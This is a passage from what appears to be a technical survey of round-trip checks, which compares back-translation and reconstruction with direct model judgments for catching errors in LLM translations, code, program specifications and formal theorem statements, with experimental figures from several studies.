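For most users, checking whether round trips identify bad translations is a more practical test than measuring a correlation. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested this on Buddhist scriptures in Pali. Few people can check such translations, so the aim was to find which passages an expert with limited time should read first.

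Three language models each translated 15,493 Pali passages into English, producing 46,479 translations. Metzger chose 3,000 of these for close study, including the 500 that looked riskiest. Three stronger models then judged each translation against the Pali text and a published English translation, and a majority vote decided the label. They found 207 major errors, such as a reversed meaning or missing essential content.

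For the round trip, a model translated each English translation back into Pali, with instructions not to reconstruct the source. The round-trip score measured how many short character sequences the new Pali shared with the original. The rival score, which needed no reverse translation, gave 70% of its weight to how unusual the Pali passage was (rare words, few stock phrases) and 30% to how far the translation differed from the other two models' translations of the same passage. Metzger also tested a direct check, in which a panel of models received the Pali and the English and gave a score from 0 to 100.

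The table shows what each method would catch if an expert read the 600 translations it ranked as riskiest, a review budget of 20%.

| Method | Major errors caught, out of 207 | Share caught | Share of the 600 with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 139 | 67.1% | 23.2% |
| Unusual source and disagreement | 147 | 71.0% | 24.5% |
| Those two combined | 150 | 72.5% | 25.0% |
| Direct check, models like the translators | 164 | 79.2% | 27.3% |
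| Direct check, stronger models | 196 | 94.7% | 32.7% |

Back-translation helps find major errors. Reading the 600 passages it flagged would catch 139 of them, compared with about 41 for 600 passages chosen at random. Of the 2,400 passages it did not flag, 68 (2.8%) had a major error, compared with 6.9% of the whole sample.

The round-trip score caught 139 errors, but 128 of them were also among the 147 that the disagreement score caught, and combining the two raised the total by only three. The disagreement score is simpler, though it requires two extra translations of every passage. Someone who already has those translations gains little from adding a round trip.

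One likely reason for the overlap is that back-translation partly measured how hard a passage was. A phrase repeated throughout the scriptures is easy to restore word for word from almost any English version. An unusual passage will come back in different Pali words even if the English is accurate. If so, difficult passages score low whether or not the translation is wrong, and the rival score measures difficulty more directly.

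The study may understate how well back-translation works, for two reasons. It compared texts only by character and word overlap, which Moon and colleagues found to be the weaker method. The strong direct check also used the same panel of three models that had produced the labels, though without the published translation, so its 94.7% partly reflects the models' agreement with their own labels. As a control, Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 translations. The strong panel scored 0.970 against the models' labels and 0.924 against Metzger's, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

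The fairer comparison is with the panel of models in the same class as the translators. None of these models had produced the labels or scored its own translations. The panel caught 164 errors, while back-translation caught 139. So for Pali, asking a model directly worked better than a round trip, even when the model was no stronger than the translators. Adding both the round trip and the rival score to the strong panel's ratings worsened its ranking from 0.970 to 0.920.

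All these figures come from a sample with more errors than usual. Metzger estimates that 2.9% of the full set of translations have a major error, and that the rival score would catch 60.6% of those, compared with 71.0% in the sample. There is no such estimate for back-translation, but the share it catches would probably fall as well.

### Round trips by large language models

Studies of recent language models report high correlations, nearly all at the system level. Skorobogat and colleagues compared round-trip scores with ratings on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and found a rank correlation of 0.94. They ranked only six items, three models each with and without a reasoning mode, so a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbours. Agreement this close would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but the sample is small,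 and Skorobogat and colleagues say that the correlation should not stand as a test on its own. The votes also rate answers to all sorts of requests in seven languages rather than translations.

Skorobogat and colleagues then tested the classical objections with 60 texts full of idioms, ambiguous words and misleading sentence structures, which each model translated through eight chains of languages. Idioms were the hardest, with 35.3% of round trips reaching the pass mark, compared with 54.8% for abstract uses of physical words. The ranking of models stayed close to the one from ordinary texts, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. The researchers take this as a sign that the method is robust. However, both rankings come from round trips, so they would still agree if translating back often masked the models' earlier mistakes in both sets of texts.

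Burkert and colleagues had three professional annotators rate 300 round trips, and the annotators' average rating had a correlation of 0.78 with the average from three model judges. Both the annotators and the models compared English with English, so the result supports the comparison step but doesn't show whether the intermediate translation was good. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the two directions can cancel out.

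Another of their findings suggests that round trips are a poor test of grammar. They asked models whether deliberately difficult sentences, written by linguists in 30 languages, were grammatical. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36, and most mistakes came from accepting faulty sentences. A model that doesn't notice a wrong case ending in Finnish may well translate the sentence into flawless English, so the error won't show in the translation.

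In a search for English sentences that would separate strong models, most of the classic difficulties no longer did so. Numbers, dates, idioms and counterfactuals came back nearly intact, but information about who did what was still lost. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" returned as "the concerns were dismissed". A lenient comparison would accept that change, although in a contract or a complaint the missing person may be the main point.

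Kopanov and Atanasova ran a larger experiment, with 80,000 translation steps. They translated 200 English passages of 200 to 250 words through Bulgarian, Russian, Chinese or combinations of these and back to English, ten times in a row. They did this with Google Translate and three small language models. They used two automatic measures, xCOMET to compare the meaning of the final English with the original, and COMET-Kiwi mainly to check whether the text still read well.

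After ten rounds, the best combination scored 0.646 out of 1 for meaning, though most of the text still read well. OpenAI's 4o-mini averaged 0.876 on COMET-Kiwi and 0.526 on xCOMET, and Google Translate averaged 0.716 and 0.222. Ten rounds are a far harsher test than the single round in a normal check, so these figures are a poor guide to how often one round trip fails. But they show that smooth English at the end is no evidence that the meaning survived.

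The same difference between system-level and item-level results also appears in this experiment with two new measures, fluency and meaning. Across the twelve combinations of translator and route, the average scores for the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.99, but individual passages varied widely around that trend. With 4o-mini, the meaning scores of individual passages had a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, while the fluency scores varied by no more than 0.03. A passage's fluency was therefore almost no help in predicting how much of its meaning was left.

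Some texts reached a fixed point, where another round trip changed nothing. Such a text would pass a round-trip check perfectly, however far it had moved from the original. When Kopanov and Atanasova read samples themselves, they found that xCOMET lowered scores too much for harmless rewording but failed to lower them for substitutions that changed the legal effect of a contract.

### Round-trip correctness for code

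Code makes the comparison easier, because a researcher can run it. Allamanis and colleagues, who have a model describe existing code and rewrite it from the description, call their score *round-trip correctness*. With *m* descriptions of the code *x* and *n* rewritten programs for each, it is the average

RTC(*x*) ≈ (1 / *mn*) Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(*x*, *x′ᵢⱼ*)

where *x′ᵢⱼ* is the *j*th program written from the *i*th description, and sim is 1 if that program passes the unit tests and 0 if it fails.

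The *forward lift* subtracts what the model achieves without a description. If *x*₀ is a program that it writes from the bare comment "TODO: Implement.", the lift is

*L*(*x*) = RTC(*x*) − average of sim(*x*, *x*₀)

To see whether the score tracks ability, they compared it with pass@1, the share of tasks for which a model's first program passes all the tests. They used HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks with human-written descriptions, and ARCADE, which has data-science tasks in notebooks. For the round trip, they removed the human descriptions and gave the model the correct solutions to describe. The last column of the table is the round-trip score minus the lift, which is the score each model achieved with no description.

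| Model, on HumanEval | pass@1 | Round-trip correctness | Forward lift | Score without a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | −0.2 | 8.5% |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3% | 10.6% | 3.3 | 7.3% |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6% | 18.3% | 9.8 | 8.5% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 3.7 | 15.2% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 20.7 | 11.0% |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 19.6 | 15.2% |
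| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 30.4 | 9.8% |

Across the seven models, the correlation between pass@1 and round-trip correctness was 0.96 on both HumanEval and ARCADE. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with one pair of neighbours swapped on HumanEval and two on ARCADE. Model size doesn't explain this, since the measures also agree on the three PaLM 2 models, which have the same number of parameters. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier and their pass@1 runs from 19.5% to 75.6%. As with the translation systems, such a wide range of ability probably makes a high correlation easier to get.

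The lift shows why the plain score can mislead. Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S* have almost the same round-trip correctness, but Nano 2 gets 15.2 of its 18.9 points without any description, so its descriptions added only 3.7 points. More than half of PaLM 2-S*'s score depends on its descriptions.

The scores also differ greatly in size. DeepSeekCoder solves 75.6% of the tasks from the human descriptions but completes only 40.2% of the round trips. Allamanis and colleagues give two reasons. The human descriptions include example inputs and outputs, which make the task easier and which the model was not asked to write. The model's own descriptions are also sometimes wrong or incomplete. The gap hardly matters for ranking models, because it affects all of them, but it matters a great deal for judging a single program, since many of the failures must come from a poor description and not from an inability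 to write the code.

In one of their examples, the code comes from a library for handling sequences. It keeps a count of recently seen elements and updates it when the oldest one drops out. Gemini Pro's first description left out the condition that this should happen only when the window is full, and its third was wrong. The second included the condition but said to "discard the oldest element", while the original code only reads that element and leaves the removal to a later step. The program rewritten from the second description did discard the element but still passed the tests because of how the data structure works, and the item scored one third.

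With three descriptions per item and one program per description, an item can score only 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, and that score might change on another run. But when Allamanis and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, the average over all of HumanEval varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.11 percentage points.

How the reconstruction is compared with the original matters as much for code as for translation. In a second experiment, each model described a change to a program and then tried to reproduce the change from its description. When only an exact match counted, Gemini Pro scored 12.9% and Gemini Nano 2 scored 5.2%. Their BLEU scores were much higher, at 73.7% and 72.3%, because an edit leaves most of a program unchanged, so even the output of a model that changed nothing would mostly match the right answer.

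### What a correlation across models leaves open

A correlation of 0.96 across models does not show that a round trip is a useful check on individual requests. Suppose a model with DeepSeekCoder's scores attempts 1,000 tasks, solving 756 and completing the round trip on 402. If it solves all 402 of those tasks, a successful round trip guarantees a correct program. If the two results are unrelated, it solves about 304 of the 402, or 75.6%, the same rate as for tasks in general, and the round trip is useless as a check. In the worst case, it solves only 158 of the 402 (39%), and a successful round trip makes a correct program less likely. The model's overall scores are the same in all three cases, so a correlation across models cannot distinguish between them. That requires results for each task, such as Metzger's counts of which errors each method caught.

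These round trips also involve no user request, so they don't measure whether an edit does what someone asked. In one of Allamanis and colleagues' editing examples, a reviewer had commented on a program, "After first command, check if JMeter has finished", but the recorded change replaced the name "localhost" with the address "127.0.0.1". Gemini Pro described that replacement in three ways, each description led back to exactly the same edit, and the round trip scored 100%. Allamanis and colleagues reasonably use the case to argue that the comment is a bad label for the edit. But if the comment is taken as a request, the edit did not carry it out, and the score did not reflect that failure.

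Min and colleagues' IdentityChain (2023) runs a model through several round trips in a row and measures whether it stays consistent with itself. According to Allamanis and colleagues, the method still needs a set of human-annotated tasks. Min and colleagues argue that consistency is a different quality from accuracy, while Allamanis and colleagues reply that their own score correlates strongly with accuracy. Both can be right, because better models tend to be more accurate and more consistent, but a model can still be consistently wrong on a given task. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for the comparison by requiring exact recovery of the original, but a model could still meet it while making the same misreading in both directions.

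## Known errors sent through the round trip: machinery manuals and buggy programs

An experimenter who plants errors knows what and where they are, and so can judge each one separately. In October 2026, Oksanen reported an experiment with 5,332 errors planted in translated farm-machinery manuals across 24 languages, with each error in its own sentence or paragraph.

One English sentence in these manuals reads "Used oil must be collected and disposed of." In the Estonian version, the planted error weakened "must" to "should", so an Estonian farmer would take a duty as advice. A back-translator that Oksanen had trained on similar manuals turned the Estonian into "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company." Because the back-translation restored "must", an English reader has no reason to suspect the Estonian text.

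The manuals all came from one manufacturer, the Kverneland Group. Oksanen used ten for training and two, for a rake and a seed drill, for testing. Simple rules changed the numbers and units. A language model made the wording changes, and a second model discarded those that did not have the intended effect. Another model later audited 192 of these changes and found 185 valid. The same small open model, EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, served as both back-translator and direct checker. Oksanen tested it in each role, both as released and after *fine-tuning* (further training) on material from the ten training manuals.

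Automatic rules sorted the back-translations into carried, repaired and garbled, and nobody read them all. Only a carried error counted as detected. An answer from the direct checker counted as a detection if it began with "Check:".

| Error type (number planted) | Example | Back-translation, as released | Back-translation, fine-tuned | Direct check, as released | Direct check, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
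| Number (1,094) | 30 hours becomes 300 hours | 97% | 93% | 26% | 85% |
| Unit (383) | 85 Nm becomes 85 N | 100% | 88% | 15% | 62% |
| Opposite word (1,098) | "switch off" becomes "switch on" | 70% | 60% | 17% | 93% |
| Obligation (756) | "must" becomes "should" | 94% | 30% | 20% | 96% |
| Negation (988) | "must not be connected" becomes "may be connected" | 85% | 66% | 28% | 98% |
| Condition (1,013) | "after cleaning" disappears | 54% | 56% | 3% | 97% |
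| All types | | 81% | 65% | 19% | 91% |
| All except conditions | | 87% | 67% | 22% | 90% |

The back-translation figures for conditions are unreliable. Oksanen read 19 back-translations of texts with a missing condition and saw the gap in all 19, but the automatic decision matched that reading in only 42% of them. The last row is therefore the better summary.

Fine-tuning made the checker better at finding errors, but it also made the back-translator carry fewer of them into English. The largest change was in weakened obligations. Before training, the back-translator carried 94% of them into English, repaired 3% and garbled 3%. After training, it carried 30%, repaired 62% and garbled 8%.

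Changed numbers nearly always survived the round trip, even though an error such as a service interval ten times too long is odd. A "should" in place of a "must" usually vanished, despite looking ordinary. These results don't fit the idea that models mainly repair absurd mistakes. A likely reason is that numbers differ from machine to machine, so a model has to copy them from the text, whereas it can predict that a manual's instructions use "must".

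### Why better training hid more errors

Fine-tuning raised the back-translator's score on COMET, a standard automatic measure of translation quality, from 80.0 to 84.9 on unmodified text. But the fine-tuned version also hid more errors, so a manufacturer choosing by COMET score would have picked the worse version for checking translations.

Most of the gain came from sentences close to ones in the training manuals. On those, the score for character overlap with the English manual rose from 52.6 to 83.0, while on new text it rose from 48.5 to 50.6. The share of back-translations that reproduced the English manual word for word rose from 1.3% to 21.1%. On new text, the share that a model judge found to have the same meaning as the English fell from 80.5% before training to 67.8% after.

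Oksanen's explanation starts with the training data, where each English sentence was the correct answer for about 20 pairs, one per language, so the model had many chances to memorise it. Also, where English has "must be checked", another language may use an imperative or an infinitive instead of a literal "must". In 40% of the pairs whose English side contained an obligation such as "must", a faithful back-translation of the foreign side would lack it. Such pairs teach the model to write "must" regardless of the foreign text.

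The method of choosing the final model also rewarded restoring the English text. After each pass through the data, Oksanen measured how closely the back-translations overlapped with the English manual and kept the version of the model with the highest overlap, which is normal practice in translation. No training pair matched a wrong translation with English that kept the mistake. The prompt's instruction not to correct anything was evidently too weak to overcome this training.

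More training made the models worse at detecting errors. Models from an earlier run that had memorised the English sentences more heavily detected only 55% of all planted errors and 17% of the weakened obligations.

Before translating any test text, Oksanen correctly predicted that fine-tuning would hide more errors in text resembling the training manuals. Across three training runs, the fine-tuned model repaired 71% to 73% of the weakened obligations in such text and 37% to 49% of those in new text. The released model had repaired only 3% of those in new text, so memorised sentences can't explain the whole increase. The fine-tuned model also seems to have learned how manuals are usually worded, although the experiment does not separate the two effects. Reused text is common in this field. In one test manual, 69% of the passages appeared word for word in the training manuals, and in the other,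 42% did.

### A visible error still needs a reader who notices it

Oksanen also checked 117 back-translations by hand, without knowing which version of the model had produced each one, and judged whether each matched the correct English or a version with the planted error. These judgments agreed with the automatic rules in 85% of cases. For weakened obligations, the error was visible in all nine back-translations from the released model and in none of the nine from the fine-tuned one.

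Clef, a model built to answer questions from a fixed list of options, did much worse at this comparison. It agreed with Oksanen in 66% of cases overall and 44% for obligations, because it treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as having the same meaning. With Clef making the comparison, fine-tuning appeared to raise detection by 4 points, because Clef mostly missed the disappearance of "should".

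The rules had the opposite advantage because they searched for the exact word planted. Oksanen's own reading was also easier than real checking because the altered version had the error marked, which it wouldn't be for someone reading a whole manual. The 87% for the released back-translator is best taken as the share of errors that stay visible, and a real reader would probably catch fewer.

### What the direct checker learned

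As released, the small model could not distinguish planted errors from unmodified passages when used as a direct checker, flagging 19% of each. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made it flag almost everything, including 99% of the unmodified passages. Fine-tuning on 17,295 examples, about half of them with a planted error, raised detection to 91% and cut alerts on unmodified passages to 3%. The improvement held for both copied and new text.

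But the checker was trained on thousands of planted errors, and the back-translator on none. Oksanen also removed many pairs with stylistic differences in obligation or negation from the checker's correct examples but left them in the back-translator's data. A back-translator trained on pairs that preserve mistakes might do much better, and Oksanen proposes this as a next step. The experiment shows that ordinary translation training damages the round-trip check, but it is weaker evidence that a direct check is better in principle.

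The gap narrows when each method is compared at its best. With conditions left out, the released back-translator kept 87% of the errors visible and the fine-tuned checker flagged 90%. They differed far more in alerts on unmodified text, with 24% for the back-translator and 3% for the checker.

The checker also missed some kinds of error that were not in its training. In training, the altered numbers were doubled, halved or multiplied by 1.5. In the test, it caught 86% to 95% of numbers that were ten times too large, but only 4% to 55% of those ten times too small, depending on the training run. It never caught "Nm" changed to "N", which turns a tightening torque into a force.

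A simple program that compares the numbers and units in the two texts fills these gaps. It found every planted number and unit error and flagged 0.8% of unmodified passages. Together with the checker, it caught 97% of all errors except those in conditions and flagged 4% of unmodified text. The program also flags harmless changes in notation. It flagged 38% of Oksanen's meaning-preserving edits, including every added thousands separator and every "N·m" in place of "Nm". The back-translation rules flagged 26% of these edits before fine-tuning and 32% after, and the fine-tuned checker flagged 13%.

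### Real translations instead of planted errors

An alert on an unmodified passage may be correct, since published translations also contain mistakes. Oksanen ran one version of the fine-tuned checker on 500 unmodified Finnish passages and read all 20 that it flagged. Only one had a real difference, a missing "whenever possible". Ten of the false alerts came from *tulee*, a normal Finnish way to express an obligation, which the checker treated as "should". In the other nine, the checker reported a missing negation where the Finnish made the same point positively or as a restriction.

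Oksanen also read 20 passages that the checker had passed. Two differed from the English, one of them only because the corpus had paired the wrong texts. In this small sample, flagged passages were no more likely to contain a mistake than passages that had passed.

Mistakes in professional translations are rare, so even a good checker's flags can be mostly false alarms. Planted errors also make the task unrealistically simple, because the translation differs from a good one in only one place. Human translators restructure whole sentences without changing the meaning, and the checker had little exposure to that.

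Human back-translation has similar trouble with real text. *Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017) compared the results of back-translation in a large European survey with native speakers' checks of the translated questions. Back-translation uncovered some problems but missed many others, and it raised quite a few false alarms. Additional people who compared the same English texts did not consistently find the same flaws.

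*Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* (Behr and Hanke, 2019) gives an example of each outcome from that study. In a question about charities, "campaigning" came back as "election campaigning", which exposed the wrong German word, *Wahlkampf*. "Downhearted and depressed" came back as "low and depressed", which looks fine, but the translation had used *depressiv*, a word that suggests the illness more than the mood. The false alarm was "a club, society or an association", which came back as "an association, a collective or a federation".

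### A general-purpose back-translator

In *AskQE*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested Google Translate as the reverse step, a more typical choice than a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on tractor manuals. They planted errors in Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese translations of English texts about COVID-19, then had GPT-4 judge whether each error could still be identified after back-translation.

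On average, about 88% of additions that changed the meaning stayed identifiable, as did 87% of omissions and 90% of alterations, such as a reversed negation. The results ranged from 83% for omissions in Tagalog to 94% for alterations in Hindi. These figures are close to the 87% for Oksanen's released model, despite the different languages, texts and translation systems. GPT-4 also had the correct and the altered translation, which revealed the error, so these figures too measure whether errors stay visible more than whether a checker would detect them. Ki and colleagues had expected a good translation system to be unlikely to mask errors. The round trip still hid more than one serious error in ten, which is a lot for medical advice.

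In Ki and colleagues' own check, a model writes questions about the English original, answers them once from the original and once from the back-translation, and compares the answers. They also tried answering the questions directly from the foreign translation, but the round trip separated serious errors from minor ones better. For Spanish, the similarity between answers fell from 0.916 for misspellings to 0.762 for alterations with the round trip, but only from 0.263 to 0.232 with the direct version.

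However, this is weak evidence against direct checks. A similarity of 0.263 for a translation whose worst error was a spelling mistake suggests that the measure could hardly match a Spanish answer with an English one. The models were also chosen for their strength in English. A direct check with a capable multilingual judge might give quite different results.

### Programs whose bugs disappear

Some researchers use the round trip to remove errors. In *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues tried to fix buggy Java programs by translating them into English or another programming language and back, without telling the model that anything was wrong. They reasoned that models tend to produce common patterns and that common patterns in code are mostly free of bugs, so each translation should bring a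 faulty program closer to the normal, correct version. For someone checking intent, each repair is a problem because the reconstruction leaves out an error that is still in the program the user will run.

In one example, a method should return the difference between each score and each guess, but the code divides one by the other. The model described the result as an array "where each index is the difference between the two arrays", so the code written from this description subtracted correctly. A user who had asked for the differences would read that description and approve the buggy program.

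Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues tested nine models, and the best result came from GPT-4 on 164 short programs with planted bugs. For 100 of them, the round trip through English produced a version that passed all the tests, and manual review confirmed 97 of these as correct. GPT-4 succeeded on only 24 of 219 bugs from real open-source projects.

A bug counted as fixed if any of ten attempts passed the tests, so the figure of 100 overstates what happens in a single check. The results at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, are a better guide. At that setting, GPT-4o-mini fixed 57 of the 164 bugs (35%), compared with 90 at its best setting. *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) allowed one attempt per bug on a similar set of Python programs. With a plain request to summarise the code, the same model fixed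 37%, and the eight models tested ranged from 26% to 45%.

These rates don't directly measure how many errors a reader would miss. If the model accurately described the division in English but then wrote a subtraction, the reader could have caught the bug. A failed repair also doesn't mean that the bug was visible, because many of the rewritten programs failed for new reasons. In Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues' experiments, most of the failed attempts passed fewer than 10% of the tests.

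A model's description of a buggy method can leave out the bug. One faulty method, `largest_prime_factor`, checked whether a candidate was prime but not whether it divided the number. A model described it as returning "the largest prime factor of the number passed in", which repeats the name and omits the fault. A method's name can also lead a model to describe the wrong task. A model described `smallest_change`, which compares elements at opposite ends of an array, as calculating the fewest coins needed to make change. The program it wrote from that description happened to be correct and passed the tests, although any user would have rejected the description.

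Twist and Zhang also tried asking the models to "be smart and infer expected functionality". With this prompt, the round trip fixed about 38% of the bugs on average, the same as with a plain request for a summary. The models may already be describing what the code was probably meant to do, even without being asked to.

Translating through another programming language removed far fewer bugs, at most five of the 164. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues suggest that models translate code between similar languages almost piece by piece and so keep the bug. That fits the case for literal reconstructions, but they tested this route only with small, older models and used the GPT models only for English. The two small models tested on both routes fixed three and four bugs through English, against none and one through C#, so most of the gap between five and 100 comes from the difference in models.

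### Mistakes that models make themselves

The mistakes that matter to a user are usually the model's own, rather than bugs someone else planted. To test these, Twist and Zhang had each model attempt 500 programming tasks, then summarise and rewrite its failed solutions without seeing the task again. With the plain summary, between 1% and 6% of the failures became correct programs, compared with 26% to 45% of the planted bugs. They explain that the summary often comes from the same misunderstanding that caused the failure.

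A failed repair does not show whether the summary would have helped the user catch a misreading. If the model misread the task and then accurately described the program it had written, the user would see the misreading in the summary. If the summary instead sounded like the original task and the model misread it again while rewriting, the user would see nothing wrong. Twist and Zhang did not compare the summaries with the tasks, so their results do not distinguish these cases.

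*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked at the models' own bugs more directly. Its reverse step leaves little room for guessing because mostly fixed rules turn the code into structured English, construct by construct. Two experienced programmers then judged whether someone who didn't know Python could recognise each bug in the English. They judged that this was possible for 156 of 191 bugs by DeepSeek V4 Flash (82%) and 169 of 203 by Claude Opus 4.7 (83%). The programmers had the tests and error messages, so again these figures count the bugs a reader could see, and a user would find fewer.

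Most of the remaining bugs involved details of Python and its libraries. A literal description can state which function the program calls and with what arguments, but a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call is right. Among the recognisable bugs, 44% to 47% came from requests that left something unspecified, for example when the program silently dropped records that the user wanted to keep. The request never mentioned those records, so comparing it with the description would not reveal a contradiction. The user has to notice the extra step and remember not having asked for it.

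## Labelled mismatches in program specifications and theorem statements

A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification, without checking whether the specification matches the request behind it. Amster and colleagues give the example of a request to sort a list. If the specification says only that the output must be in increasing order, a verifier will prove correct a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, but no proof about the code can reveal this omission.

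Theorem statements can go wrong in the same way. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) includes a school problem that gives an equation about the sums of a sequence and asks for a proof that the sequence is arithmetic. A model built for formalization turned it into a Lean statement that lists "the sequence is arithmetic" among its assumptions, so the statement is easy to prove, but proving it doesn't solve the original problem.

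Such errors are not rare. Amster and colleagues report that the makers of one benchmark for verified programs manually reviewed their specifications and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were poor translations of the task.

To measure how well a check catches these errors, researchers need requests paired with specifications that are known to be either faithful or mismatched. With both kinds of pair, they can measure the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and they can also run a direct check on the same pairs.

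### Clover's six checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) built such a collection from 60 textbook programs in Dafny. Each program has a docstring (an English description of what it does), annotations (its contract) and code. Its tool accepts a program only if it passes six checks. One is ordinary verification of the code against the annotations. In the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds one part from another, and the tool compares the result with the original.

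Only two of these five checks regenerate the request, as a round-trip check does. GPT-4 writes a new docstring from the annotations in one and from the code in the other. A separate call to GPT-4 then compares the new docstring with the original. Two more checks repeat the forward step by writing new annotations or new code from the docstring. The fifth rebuilds the code from the annotations and doesn't use the docstring.

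Sun and colleagues also made incorrect versions of every program, all of which still pass the verifier. The table shows each check's results from a single run.

| Check | Correct programs accepted | Rejected: altered docstring | Rejected: weakened contract | Rejected: altered contract and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations to docstring (round trip) | 100% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Code to docstring (round trip) | 97% | 95% | 0% | 72% |
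| Docstring to annotations | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Docstring to code | 82% | 65% | 18% | 97% |
| Annotations to code | 88% | 12% | 43% | 55% |
| All six together | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The round trip from the annotations never raised a false alarm, but it missed 60% of the weakened contracts. Sun and colleagues attribute these misses to the comparison, which "skews towards acceptance". GPT-4 often overlooked an omission or addition if the two docstrings did not contradict each other, and a weakened contract is an omission, like the missing line in the sorting example. The round trip from the code missed all of the weakened contracts, because the code in these versions is unaltered and the only part of the contract that this check includes is the preconditions, which say what inputs are allowed.

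Rewriting the annotations from the docstring caught nearly every mismatch, because this check requires Dafny to prove that the new annotations are equivalent to the old. Some of that success is accidental, because GPT-4 often wrote invalid Dafny, which causes the check to reject a program whether or not it is correct. Invalid Dafny is also the main reason the check rejected 15% of the correct programs.

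Repeating the checks weakened the round trip further. When Sun and colleagues ran each check ten times and counted any success as a pass, the tool accepted 87% of the correct programs and still none of the incorrect ones. But the round trip from the annotations now rejected only 57%, 22% and 45% of the three kinds of incorrect program.

The full tool also found mistakes that nobody had planted. Of 33 suitable programs in another team's collection, it accepted 24, all correct, and rejected nine. Six of the nine had real errors, mostly docstrings that contradicted the contract. In another test, GPT-4 wrote code and annotations from the docstring alone, with 20 tries per program. GPT-4 produced at least one correct version for 41 of the 60 programs. The tool accepted a correct version for 39 of these and never accepted an incorrect one.

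Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that a single reconstruction check should work. They assume that when two parts do not match, the model's most likely reconstruction will rarely equal the original. That assumption rules out most repaired errors and shared misreadings in advance. The experiment can't show how often the assumption holds, because a pass caused by a lenient comparison looks the same as one caused by a repaired error.

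### Rewrites that leave the meaning alone

Sun and colleagues did not test a direct check alongside Clover, so it is unclear whether the round trips added anything to such a check. Their correct programs were all unedited originals and their incorrect ones had all been edited, so a judge could have scored well by spotting signs of editing without understanding the contract.

In October 2026, Amster and colleagues published claimcheck, the tool from the array example, with a benchmark that addresses both. Each of the benchmark's 3,234 rows pairs a request with a formal text; 1,854 rows are faithful and 1,380 are mismatched. The 362 Dafny rows come from Clover's programs. The other 2,872 come from PutnamBench, which states the same mathematics competition problems in three proof languages, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

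Of the faithful rows, 1,029 are *controls*, in which the formal text looks different but means the same. For example, the contract for a program that swaps two integers has two lines, one for each variable, and the control joins them into one line with "and". One mismatched version has a contract that requires the program to return both numbers unchanged. Another keeps the contract but changes the request to "Assign the second integer to the first integer."

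The controls for the mathematical statements add logical padding, such as a double negation or "true and" in front of the statement. The mismatched versions negate the statement or replace "for all" with "there exists", and some in Lean change a number or an inequality sign. Amster and colleagues used Dafny and Lean to prove that each control in those languages is equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, they relied on rules of logic that hold for any statement.

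Claude Haiku 4.5 performed the blind reverse step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared its description with the request. For the direct check, Sonnet received the request and the formal text in a single call. One version of this call asked the question without hints, and the other added the hints given to the round trip's judge, which list harmless rewrites and the kinds of mismatch to look for. The version with hints is the fairer comparison, because the round trip might beat the other version only by having more information in its prompt.

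Amster and colleagues score each method by *macro recall*, the average of the share of faithful rows it passes and the share of mismatched rows it flags. With detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *a*,

macro recall = [(1 − *a*) + *d*] / 2

A judge that always answers "faithful" scores 50%, as does one that always answers "mismatched", however many rows of each kind there are.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
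|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct check, bare question | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct check with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Round trip, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Round trip | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The round trip beat the direct check with hints by 4.2 to 6.0 points and the bare question by 8.2 to 9.8 points, so the hints account for a good part of the larger gap. On every language, the round trip corrected more of the direct check's mistakes than it added. On Dafny, for example, it got 24 rows right that the direct check got wrong, and 9 wrong that the direct check got right. A difference that large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

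Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Depending on the language, the direct check with hints passed 66.5% to 85.6% of the faithful rows, and the round trip passed 77.8% to 91.7%. The round trip did better on untouched originals as well as controls, so the gain did not come only from handling padding better.

Detection changed less, and in three languages it got worse. It rose from 92.3% to 94.5% on Dafny, but fell by up to 3.3 points on Isabelle and Rocq. On Lean it fell from 95.9% to 88.4%. What that means in practice is easier to see with 1,000 Lean statements, 100 of them wrong. (The false alarm rates, 29.5% and 12.6%, follow from the macro recall and the detection rate.)

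| Result for 1,000 Lean statements, 100 wrong | Direct check with hints | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements missed | 4 | 12 |
| False alarms | 266 | 113 |
| Chance of error after a pass | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Chance of error after a flag | 27% | 44% |

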